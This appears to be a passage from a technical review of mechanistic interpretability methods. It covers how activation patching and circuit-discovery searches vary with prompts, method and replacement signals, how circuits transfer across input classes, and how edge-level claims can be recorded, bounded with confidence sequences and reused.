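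Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this happens by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had relied on them. The most vulnerable method uses gradient descent to find a direction in the signal that controls the answer. When it could use pathways that drove individual units outside their normal range, 81–100% of its successes at changing "he" to "she" or the reverse relied on those pathways. Measuring how far the signal had moved from its natural distribution didn't help identify these cases. On this task, the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural signals than the genuine ones.

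Ordinary patches in unmodified models looked much safer. Liu and Chen found no successful full patch that depended on later neurons leaving their normal range, and at most 0.8% of successes did so for any standard intervention. The exception was the gradient search in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on verb agreement looked suspicious when they barred the search from the most obvious directions.

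This is only partly reassuring about patching. In models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80–94% of misleading successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neurons was unusual. The full patches also replaced the whole residual stream at one position with its value from a real run. Unusual combinations are more likely in edge patching, which mixes signals from two runs, and in circuit tests, which can mix signals from thousands.

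Whether an unnatural state is a problem depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues point out that a researcher may need to change a direction to show that the model ignores it. Liu and Chen accept such states for the claim that a signal is *sufficient* to control behaviour, because that claim doesn't require the model to normally use the signal that way. Setting a head's output to zero is also the right test for someone who plans to delete the head to make the model smaller, since a deleted head contributes zero.

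### Choosing a replacement

Miller and colleagues recommend zeros for an IOI circuit that should include the mechanism for deciding to output a name, and averages for one that takes this decision as given. The same reasoning gives a suitable replacement for other questions:

| Question | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Does the edge carry the information that differs between these two prompts? | The value from the other prompt |
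| Does it carry anything that varies across this class of inputs? | Values from many inputs, or an average over a large reference set |
| Does the model need anything on this edge, including what never varies? | Zeros |
| How well could the model do without input-specific information from this component? | The optimal constant |
| Does the effect depend on the size of the change? | Several strengths of noise, or blends of two signals |

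Testing an edge with two replacements can reveal more than either alone. If the edge has an effect under zeros but not under values from many other inputs, it may carry information that is the same across inputs, like the positions in X-Proportion, or the zeros may have put the model in a state it never normally reaches. For X-Proportion, swapping in the value from a different token position would distinguish these explanations, because it changes the position while keeping the value within its normal range.

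## When two graphs differ, has the mechanism changed?

Two graphs of the same model can differ because the prompts happened to differ, because researchers searched in different ways, or because the model computes the answer differently on different inputs. The graphs alone often can't show which.

Take the earlier component that outputs y = max(a, b), with corrupted signals of 0. A search on one input class, say questions, keeps only the edge that carries a. A search on statements keeps only the edge that carries b. At least two situations could produce this pair of graphs:

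| | Signals on questions | Signals on statements | Edge a alone, on statements | Edge b alone, on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant signals | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 1 | y = 1 | y = 1 |
| Separate signals | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 | y = 0 | y = 0 |

If the signals are redundant, either edge is enough, and each search happened to keep a different one. If the signals are separate, the network relies on different edges for questions and statements. The two graphs share no edges in either case, but testing each circuit on the other class distinguishes the two cases.

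### Sampling noise

Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts for IOI and year completion. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often close to half its average, while for EAP's estimates it often exceeded the average.

Averaging reduces the influence of this variation, which isn't an error. If the standard deviation is half the average, the mean over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5%. But a search has to rank edges, and many edges near the cut-off have almost equal averages. Suppose two edges have true averages of 1.00 and 0.99, and their effects vary independently. With 100 prompts, the weaker edge has the higher measured average about 44% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, this still happens about 8% of the time.

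To see how much this changes whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement (bootstrap resampling). They ran EAP-IG on each and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They did the same with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
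|---|---|---|---|
| Year completion, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Year completion, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
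| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

A Jaccard index of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The averages for bootstrapping and paraphrasing aren't directly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. On the five rows with results for both, the bootstrapping average is only 0.43.

These results show that resampling the same prompts can change a circuit a lot, but they are poor evidence for the surprising conclusion that resampling changes circuits more than rewording does. A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a fresh dataset of the same size, so it should give about the same overlap as new prompts if nothing else differs. Something else probably did differ between the bootstrap and new-prompt experiments, since the IOI circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the first but only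 15% in the second.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only GPT-2 small's verb-agreement circuit, which has a single edge, meets this standard.

Some of this noise comes from the scoring method. Wu and colleagues took about 10,000 prompts per task, drew four samples of 1,000, and found a circuit for each sample. They did this separately for each template, so differences in template mix couldn't add to the variation. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did. The two methods' circuits were also similarly faithful. This matters because a method that returned the same edges for any data would have perfect overlap, but we would learn nothing about the model from it.

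### Differences caused by the method

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the search, comparing seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and replacement signal on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They measured each circuit's overlap with the most typical of the seven. The overlap was 0.086 for the circuit that one version of EAP-IG found for year completion, and 0.071 for the IOI circuit found by a method that averages the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs.

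The circuits behind these dramatic-looking numbers were tiny, with between 3 and 33 edges each. The overlap of 0.086 comes from circuits with 10 and 28 edges that share three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. The overlap of 0.071 comes from circuits with nine and six edges that share one.

Many of the circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. The IOI circuits disagreed with the model on 69–82% of prompts. If neither of two graphs reproduces a behaviour, the difference between them is weak evidence of how the model produces it. The year-completion result is more informative, since six of those seven circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts.

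In GPT-2 small, a 5-edge IOI circuit and a 20-edge one shared only one edge, but both disagreed with the model on 10–12% of prompts. These similar rates may not mean that the circuits are two equally good explanations. The test may have been too easy, since the single-edge circuit for verb agreement disagreed with the model on only 6% of prompts.

Different methods also consistently leave out nearly all edges and include the same few strong ones, so they differ mostly on the edges in between. For year completion in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits while varying the data and the search settings together. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. The most common edge, from the MLP block of layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92%.

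### One computation, many graphs

Makou and colleagues designed an experiment that keeps the task the same and varies only the frequency of the input words. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. The words are not meaningfully related, so the task requires the same copying rule whether they are rare or common.

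One study sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. It ran ACDC on five Pythia models, three times per condition with fresh prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
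|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

On the 1.4B model, the ACDC graphs for rare and common words share little more than half of their edges, but two runs on the same frequency band differ almost as much. Someone who ran ACDC only once per band would miss this variation and could easily conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. The frequency band does change which edges ACDC keeps, since the gap between the two overlap columns is statistically reliable in every model, but it accounts for only a small part of the difference.

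The circuits also work almost as well on other bands as on their own, losing one to three percentage points in four of the models. The 70M model does the task poorly even without ablation, so its results are weaker evidence.

Circuits transferred much better in one direction than the other, which the averages don't show. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92.1% on the two higher-frequency bands, while transfer in the other direction gave only 71.7%. Circuits from rarer words are larger, and prompts with common words are easier for the circuits, so the first figure comes from large circuits on easy prompts and the second from small circuits on hard ones. The 71.7% alone therefore doesn't show that transfer failed. Averaging over every pairing of circuit and band cancels both advantages, leaving a benefit of about two points for testing a circuit on the band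 it came from.

Makou and colleagues then found that the edges shared by all five conditions recovered 14–71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Edges present in at least three of the five closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M. Requiring an edge to appear in every graph was therefore too strict. If two routes are interchangeable, one search may keep the first and another the second, so neither appears in all the graphs.

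Most edges that appeared in only one condition were unstable. About 1% of them recurred in all three runs, compared with 57–82% of the edges common to all five conditions. The single-condition edges also ranked near or beyond the cut-off when the researchers scored them separately with EAP-IG. These results fit the idea that small changes in the data determine which borderline edges are kept.

One of the study's tests is weaker evidence than it appears. Makou and colleagues report that adding one band's "specific" edges to the universal core raised accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as it did on that band. But the reported gains equal the entire accuracy gap between the core and the full circuits, so they seem to have added all of the band's edges outside the core, including those it shared with other bands. If so, the test repeats the transfer test of whole circuits and doesn't isolate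 the edges unique to one band.

The pattern also appeared in verb agreement, where circuits from three length-matched frequency bands had an average advantage of 0.2–1.9 percentage points on their own band. The edges shared by most conditions matched the accuracy of the full circuits. However, rare words did not consistently give larger circuits, and the asymmetry in transfer was reversed in four of the five models. The larger circuits for rare words and the direction of the transfer asymmetry in the copying experiment are therefore not general effects of frequency.

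Other studies have deliberately searched for several graphs of one behaviour and found them. Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, who trained small networks on logical functions and listed every possible explanation. They found many circuits with zero error, and the number grew rapidly with the size of the network. Unlike with sampling noise, more data would not have helped to choose between them. In language models, Xi Chen and colleagues (2026) penalised overlap during the search and found structurally distinct circuits that were all faithful on the same task.

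It is still unclear why several graphs fit. The model may contain several complete routes to the answer, or it may have one route that tolerates the loss of many different edges. Makou and colleagues' results are consistent with both explanations. A researcher could distinguish them by ablating several of the alternative circuits in the full model, separately and together.

### Edges or whole components?

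The way researchers test a circuit can hide differences between graphs. In an edge-level test, only the selected edges carry clean signals, whereas a source-level test keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one is selected.

In the toy network, A feeds both B and the output. The circuit that runs from A through B to the output, without A's direct edge, had an edge-level faithfulness of 0.67. A source-level test also keeps the direct edge, because A has a selected edge to B. The output then returns to 7 and the faithfulness rises to 1, although the graph is still missing an edge that carries a third of the effect.

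Makou and colleagues measured this inflation on the edges common to all five conditions. Source-level testing inflated accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and by 85 in the 1.4B model. In the 1.4B model, this set of shared edges was badly incomplete but looked nearly perfect in the source-level test.

Source-level tests also can't distinguish two graphs whose edges start from the same components, even if the edges differ. A successful source-level transfer is therefore evidence only of shared components. Makou and colleagues say that most earlier comparisons of circuits across conditions used this kind of test, so those comparisons provide weaker evidence for shared edges than their scores suggest.

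### What counts as overlap?

Even when the graphs are fixed, their measured overlap depends on which parts researchers compare. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers that predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary dense model with one trained so that 75% of its weights are zero. The models were trained separately, so their mechanisms could easily differ.

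For each model, Sheng and Fu listed the ten attention heads with the most selected connections. On proofs that both models solved, the two lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.666, which corresponds to eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke ties in numerical order, so both lists tended to fill up with the same low-numbered heads. When they broke the ties at random, using the same graphs and scores, the index fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

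They also grouped connections by layer, by the types of component they joined, and by whether those components appeared in circuits for simpler proofs. The ten highest-scoring groups had an overlap of 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random groups drawn in proportion to their scores, so there was no clear evidence of shared structure at this level either.

Chance overlap can also be very high. Repeated extraction from the same model gave an overlap of 0.78–0.80 between connection groups, but for the sparse model, a random baseline of the same size gave 0.75–0.77. (The rankings of the groups did agree more than chance would predict.) A fixed standard such as 0.8 can therefore be too lenient for some graphs and too strict for others. For two random circuits that each contain a share p of all edges, the expected index is roughly p / (2 − p). This is about 0.18 for Pythia-70M's circuits in the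 copying task and 0.01 for Pythia-1.4B's, so the smaller model's overlap is higher partly because its circuits contain a larger share of the edges.

The choice of graph matters too. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds:

- a compact circuit of attention outputs and MLP neurons that preserves the model's predictions
- a broader graph that also includes the parts that read, write and route information
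- the smallest tested graph that keeps the loss within a set budget

They used these to ask which of three starting points for reinforcement learning led to the smallest graphs. For each kind of graph, the order stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented queries and keys. But for the graph with a loss budget, the order changed when the budget rose from 0.04 to 0.08. So a claim that one form of training produces smaller circuits can be true at one budget and false at another. Even when the order of sizes is stable, the search may have found different components each time.

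### Differences that are probably real

Graphs can also differ because the mechanism has changed. Rai and colleagues' circuits for arithmetic and entity binding almost completely failed on each other's prompts, unlike the frequency circuits. But clear cases were rare among variants of a single task, where only 7 of 136 pairs failed in both directions.

Templates seem to matter more than word frequency. Wu and colleagues' two groups of verb-agreement templates had almost no edges in common, while changing the frequency band changed overlap by at most 0.032. Resampling noise can't explain such a clean split between templates, but interchangeable routes could, if each template consistently favoured one route. One prompt's circuit pushed another prompt's verb in the wrong direction, which suggests a real difference in mechanism, but this is only one example.

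Sheng and Fu have more direct evidence that extra components can matter for particular inputs. Some of their proofs combine two rules that the model also uses separately. In the sparse model, they ablated the components that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but in neither single-rule circuit. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or above.

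We would expect this result if the model used those components to combine rules. But harder tasks may be more fragile, so damaging other components might have had a similar effect. Sheng and Fu checked this by comparing small, matched groups of components from inside and outside the extra set. The group that mattered more for the combined proofs varied by task, so the evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others.

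The opposite mistake is to assume that matching graphs show the same mechanism. GPT-2's name mover head 9.9 uses different signals to find the right name depending on the order of the names, so two graphs could contain the same edge even though the information it carries has changed.

### Testing for a changed computation

**Repeated extraction.** Running the search several times on each input class shows how much graphs differ when the class stays the same. A difference between classes needs an explanation beyond noise only if it is larger than this variation. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs per class, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. They also recommend keeping the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiment.

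Repeating the search only shows whether a difference is consistent, which isn't enough to tell whether the mechanism has changed. The frequency bands consistently affected which edges were chosen but had almost no effect on what the circuits could do. Repeating the search with the same settings also repeats any bias in the method, so a researcher who suspects the method has to run a different one on both classes. When Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG, it chose quite different edges from ACDC, but its circuits did at most 4.6 percentage points better on their own band than on others.

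Running each circuit on the other's class of inputs is the most direct test of whether the mechanism has changed, and it takes little compute once the circuits exist. Extracting the 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, while testing one on another band takes a few hundred prompts. If both circuits work on both classes, their different edges don't show that the mechanisms differ. If each fails on the other's class, the mechanisms probably differ, provided that each works on its own class and the failure isn't a side effect of the ablation.

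A successful transfer is less informative for large circuits, which may contain both mechanisms. ACDC kept or deleted each edge at all token positions together, so a circuit would also transfer if the model used the same edge at different positions for rare and common words. Makou and colleagues compared edge scores by position and found only very small differences of this kind.

The report of a transfer test should also state how small a difference the test could have detected. The copying experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The advantages it found were 1.6–2.9 points, close to that limit.

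Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to swapped signals, but that is doubtful. When they ablated with averages instead, the estimated advantage grew to between 4.8 and 6.9 points in the three largest models, and lost significance because the results varied more. As they note about verb agreement, a significant result under one intervention and a non-significant one under another don't show that the two interventions disagree. A small amount of specialisation therefore remains possible.

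Researchers can also test whether the mechanism has changed by swapping internal states, which doesn't rely on any circuit. Makou and colleagues ran the model on a sequence from one frequency band and replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a sequence in another band. If the model uses the same internal format for both bands, it should output the answer to the sequence that supplied the new state. In models above 70M parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time, and the success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 points.

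The swaps used the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in the 160M and 410M models and the third-to-last in the 1B and 1.4B models. By then, the residual stream already contains the answer, so the test shows only that the final steps treat answers from all bands alike. The earlier steps could still have found those answers in different ways. Comparing swaps within and between bands at every layer, and at the positions where heads match the repeated words, would test more of the computation.

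The earlier processing does differ. Makou and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer directly into predictions. The prediction settled 61–72% of the way through the network for common words and 78–90% for rare words. The researchers don't know why. The model can evidently process two classes differently without the circuit's edges revealing it.

When tests find no change, researchers need a known positive case to show that the tests would have detected one. Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads disrupted copying but not table lookup, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse, so the two rules used different components. The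 researchers then ran the same search and transfer tests on these six models.

| | Two rules | Rare and common words |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a condition | 0.79 | 0.39–0.80 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.21 | 0.37–0.76 |
| Accuracy on own condition | 0.999 | 0.42–0.96 |
| Accuracy on other conditions | 0.577 | 0.39–0.95 |

The tests detected the difference in all six models. The score measures how often the model prefers the right answer to the other rule's answer, so an accuracy of 0.577 is close to chance. The contrast with word frequency is strong evidence that the models don't use separate mechanisms of this kind for rare and common words.

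But copying with attention heads and recalling a table with MLP blocks are about as different as two mechanisms in a small transformer can be. Success on this control doesn't show that the tests would detect two mechanisms that share most of their heads, or a second mechanism that contributes only a tenth of the answer. To rule out differences that small, researchers would need a control with a similarly small difference.

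## How should scoped edges be recorded, merged and reused?

To compare or combine two graphs, a researcher has to know which experiment supports each edge. The details of the experiment are usually in a methods section or in code, so they are lost when someone copies only the diagram. Keeping a short record of the experiment with each edge prevents this.

### A record for one edge

The table gives a record for the edge from head 8.6 to the name mover head 9.9 in the IOI circuit. The design is the IOI study's path patching with a single receiver. The sample size and results are invented to show the format.

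| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, original released weights |
| Sender | Output of head 8.6 at the last token ("to") |
| Receiver and channel | Query of head 9.9 at the last token |
| Input class | 15 IOI templates with the indirect object first; random names, places and objects |
| Sampling | 100 prompts per template, 1,500 in all (invented); includes prompts the model gets wrong |
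| Metric | Logit of the indirect object minus logit of the subject |
| Sign and averaging | Patched minus unpatched, so negative means the edge supports the right name; plain average |
| Replacement | Head 8.6's output on the same template with three unrelated names |
| Direction | Noising |
| Frozen | All other attention heads, while head 9.9 computes its new query |
| Recomputed | MLP blocks and layer normalisation; then everything after head 9.9 |
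| Effect | −0.40 (invented) |
| Standard deviation across prompts | 0.80 (invented) |
| 95% interval | −0.44 to −0.36 (invented) |
| Selection | Edge chosen before the measurement (invented) |
| Not tested | Other name order, metrics, replacements and checkpoints |

Some of these fields are easy to leave out, but without the channel, "8.6 to 9.9" could mean the query, key or value connection. A reader also needs the lists of frozen and recomputed components to tell that this edge includes the route through the MLP block of layer 8. The selection field matters because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large, so anyone who picks the top edge from a search should measure it again on new prompts.

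The interval also depends on what the prompts are meant to represent. The average is accurate to about ±0.04 for these 15 templates. If the averages for the individual templates have a standard deviation of 0.30, the 95% interval for the average over new templates widens to about −0.57 to −0.23, because the experiment then has only 15 data points. Even this wider interval assumes that the templates are a random sample of possible wordings, and hand-written templates aren't a random sample.

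### What does the record leave open?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to name the exact quantity they are measuring (the estimand), the manipulations that define it (the intervention class), and the explanations that their evidence can't tell apart (the equivalence class). They illustrate the equivalence class with two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

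The record above covers the estimand and the intervention, but it also needs an entry for explanations the experiment hasn't ruled out. In the IOI example, the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so the patch removes both the repeated name's identity and its position. Head 9.9 might depend on either one. A corrupted prompt that replaced "Mary", "John" and "John" with "Anna", "Tom" and "Tom" would keep the position and change only the identity.

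Joshi and colleagues' checklist also includes a check on whether a claim is worded more strongly than the evidence supports. They use Pearl's three levels of causal question: whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a particular outcome would have been different under other conditions. In a pilot study of 50 papers, they judged that 53.5% of 185 claims could be read as being at a higher level than the method supports. In a typical case, a paper described a patching experiment as finding "the" circuit.

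The exact share is unreliable. A language model did the main annotation with human oversight, and when seven models rated the same claims with a fixed prompt, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The standard is also inconsistent, because the annotation guide treats "encodes" as a claim about what would have happened, while the checklist treats it as a claim about association.

Anyone with the weights can test a counterfactual claim about a single edge by rerunning the same prompt with the edge patched. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for this case. They point out that a counterfactual requires a statement of what stays fixed, and the edge's record includes one. It is harder to show that an edge is the only route to an answer, because measuring one edge can't rule out other routes.

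Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, another paper whose title begins with that word, propose a disclosure rule for papers that make causal claims. The abstract should say that the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For the IOI study, they would list three assumptions:

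- The circuit contains every route the model uses for the task.
- Patching doesn't activate parallel routes.
- The logit difference captures the behaviour.

None of the ten papers Lin and Liu audited had a section on such assumptions. Eight relied wholly or partly on a score such as faithfulness instead. Lin and Liu also report no such section in a further 30 papers, but their coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they couldn't tell what the full texts contained. Their criticism of the IOI study is somewhat harsh, since Wang and colleagues did test their circuit for completeness and found the backup heads.

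A single edge needs few of these assumptions. "Patching this signal changed the logit difference by −0.40 on these prompts" reports an experimental result, with only sampling error in doubt. Calling the edge part of *the mechanism* for IOI depends on the assumptions, so the list of them belongs with the graph.

### Intervals that survive repeated checking

An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. People often check after a few hundred prompts and stop when the results seem clear, which makes a false conclusion more likely.

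Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces the ordinary interval with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% probability that *all* of them contain the true average. The researcher can therefore check as often as they like and stop at any point. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest versions of the two intervals have these half-widths:

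fixed sample size: √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

any stopping time: √( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here n is the number of prompts and δ is the permitted error probability, which is 0.05 for a 95% guarantee. The δₙ for all sample sizes add up to δ, so the chance that any interval is wrong stays below 5%. With 1,000 prompts, the half-width is 0.043 for the fixed sample and 0.095 for the sequence.

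Neither formula accounts for how much the scores vary. Asiaee's preferred version does, by simulating a gambler who bets against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 20. The method rules out every value against which the gambler reaches that multiple.

Asiaee applied both versions to five IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the clean logit difference that returned when the circuit's heads received their clean signals:

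recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), limited to between 0 and 1

The 13-head circuit had an average recovery of 0.972. The betting method needed 102 prompts to certify a recovery of at least 0.90, and 357 for 0.95. The simple sequence needed 1,875 prompts for 0.90 and had not certified 0.95 after 2,000.

This score would be a poor choice for single edges because limiting it to between 0 and 1 gives an edge that opposes the right answer a score of 0, the same as an edge that does nothing. One alternative is to limit the raw effect to a range such as −4 to 4 logits. That range is eight times as wide, so with 1,500 prompts even the simple fixed-sample interval would be ±0.28, too wide to be much use for an effect of −0.40. Accounting for the variation therefore matters even more for edges than for circuits.

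Testing many edges requires a correction, because some will look important by chance. Asiaee suggests dividing δ by the number of edges. For all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, this makes the simple fixed-sample interval about twice as wide, so the same precision takes about four times as many prompts.

The guarantee applies only to the stated scope. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a small digit-recognition network, then swapped values between inputs in both the original and the reduced network. The two networks agreed on 99.0% of tests when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Certifying the agreement rate at 10% would not support a claim about the rate at 50%. Asiaee also notes that no interval can show whether the metric captures the mechanism of interest.

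### Untested edges and weak edges

Most diagrams leave out an edge both when nobody tested it and when a test found almost no effect. Suppose a researcher decides in advance that effects smaller than 0.05 logits don't matter. The possible results then include these:

| Status | Example |
|---|---|
| Found important | −0.40 ± 0.04 |
| Found weak | −0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Inconclusive | −0.02 ± 0.50 |
| Estimated only | Gradient score of 0, no patching |
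| Untested | No value |

The weak and inconclusive edges have the same estimate, but only the weak edge's result rules out an important effect. The gradient score of 0 may come from saturated attention, so it shouldn't count as a weak result. "Weak" also applies only within the scope, since noising an edge can have no effect when another edge duplicates it.

Separating untested edges from rejected ones changes how similar two graphs look. Suppose one study tests 100 edges and keeps 20. A second study tests 50 of the same 100 edges, including 10 of the 20 that the first study kept, and keeps only those 10. The ordinary Jaccard index is 10/20, or 0.5. Restricted to the 50 edges that both studies tested, it is 1, because the studies agree on all of them.

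### Which edges can share a graph?

Edges can share a graph when they have the same model, input class, metric and intervention, which makes their sizes and signs comparable. The assembled graph still needs a joint test, because the edges' combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

In earlier work on joint tests, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict ones:

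- **Equivalence.** The circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts, with 40–60% counting as a pass.
- **Independence.** With the circuit ablated, the rest of the model should give scores unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing a useless one. To get useless edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed one new edge at a time.

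Two circuits in models compiled from known programs passed all three tests. The IOI circuit failed all three, and about 20% of its edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. It was still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. A pass on these tests is weaker evidence than a failure, because it means only that the test found no violation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a violation.

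Edges with different scopes can appear in the same database or even the same drawing, but each needs its own label. If only the input class differs, the average effects can be combined exactly:

effect on the mixture = p × effect on class 1 + (1 − p) × effect on class 2

where p is the share of inputs from class 1. An edge with an effect of −0.8 on questions and +0.4 on statements has an average effect of −0.2 on an even mixture, and 0 when a third of the inputs are questions. The calculation doesn't work backwards, so a merged record should keep both original values. No such formula converts between metrics or between replacement signals. An edge measured with logit difference and with KL divergence simply has two records.

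### A path that exists for no input

Dropping the labels can create a route that the model never uses. Take a network that treats questions and statements differently. Components A and C send signals a and c to B, which passes its output to D and E:

| | On questions | On statements |
|---|---|---|
| B outputs | b = a | b = c |
| D outputs | d = b | d = 0 |
| E outputs | e = 0 | e = b |
| Output | y = d + e | y = d + e |

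On clean inputs a and c are both 1, and on corrupted inputs they are both 0. A corrupted question is still a question. Noising each edge has the following effect on y:

| Edge | Questions | Statements | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C to B | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| B to D | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B to E | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

With the labels, the graph has one route for questions, A to B to D, and one for statements, C to B to E. Without them, a reader can also trace A to B to E. But A never affects E through B, because B has no effect on E when the input is a question and A has no effect on B when it is a statement.

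Matching labels don't fully solve the problem. If someone measured all four edges on an even mixture, the edges would have the same scope and the same effect, −0.5, but the false path would still appear. A faithfulness test wouldn't detect it, because the four edges together reproduce the network perfectly.

A claim about a chain therefore needs a test of the whole path under one scope. In this example, the test changes A's signal to B, passes B's changed output only to E, and measures y. The effect is zero for both questions and statements. Without this test, the two edges support only two separate claims, even if their records match.

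### When can an edge be assumed to hold for other inputs?

In causal inference, the theory of transportability covers when an effect measured in one setting applies in another. Joshi and colleagues trace it to work by Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, and say that interpretability research has largely not adopted it. They connect its absence to failures in model editing, such as when a changed fact can revert if someone rephrases the question.

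In plain terms, the researcher has to know which differences between the two settings could change the effect, and then adjust for them. Suppose an edge has an effect of −0.7 when the indirect object comes first and −0.1 when the subject comes first (both numbers are invented). In a new set of prompts, the subject comes first 80% of the time. The predicted average is

0.2 × (−0.7) + 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.22

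The prediction is valid if the effect for each name order is the same in the new prompts as in the old ones. It would fail if the new prompts were longer and length also changed the effect. It does not cover prompts with three names, because the original experiment had none.

Researchers can reasonably assume that an edge holds on new inputs if those inputs differ from the tested ones only in ways that earlier tests showed to have no effect on the edge, or an effect of known size. If the new prompts are available, measuring the edge again is usually easier than defending the assumption. Transportability matters most for inputs that nobody has yet, such as what users will type next month.

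### Further training and other models

A record for one checkpoint may not describe the next. *Navigating by Old Maps* tracked the circuits of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B through fine-tuning on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification. It measured change by summing the absolute differences in edge effects between the original model and each later checkpoint. The circuits changed substantially, even for a gender task on which accuracy was above 85% before fine-tuning.

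Edges in the attention layers changed more than those in the MLP blocks. When the study trained Mistral-7B to forget dangerous biology facts, for example, the distance was 0.84 for attention and 0.57 for MLP blocks. Part of this gap may be measurement noise, because attention edges also varied more when only the data sample changed. Their rank correlation between samples was 0.78, compared with 0.96 for MLP blocks.

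After a model is trained further, an old record of its edges is best treated as a prediction about the updated model. Retesting the edges in the graph shows which have weakened, but finding edges that have become important takes a new search.

Reusing an edge in a separately trained model is harder because component names no longer correspond. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, even for two models with the same architecture and training data. He suggests looking instead at whether heads in different models have the same function, appear at a similar depth, develop at the same point in training, connect to similar components, or occupy a similar region of weight space.

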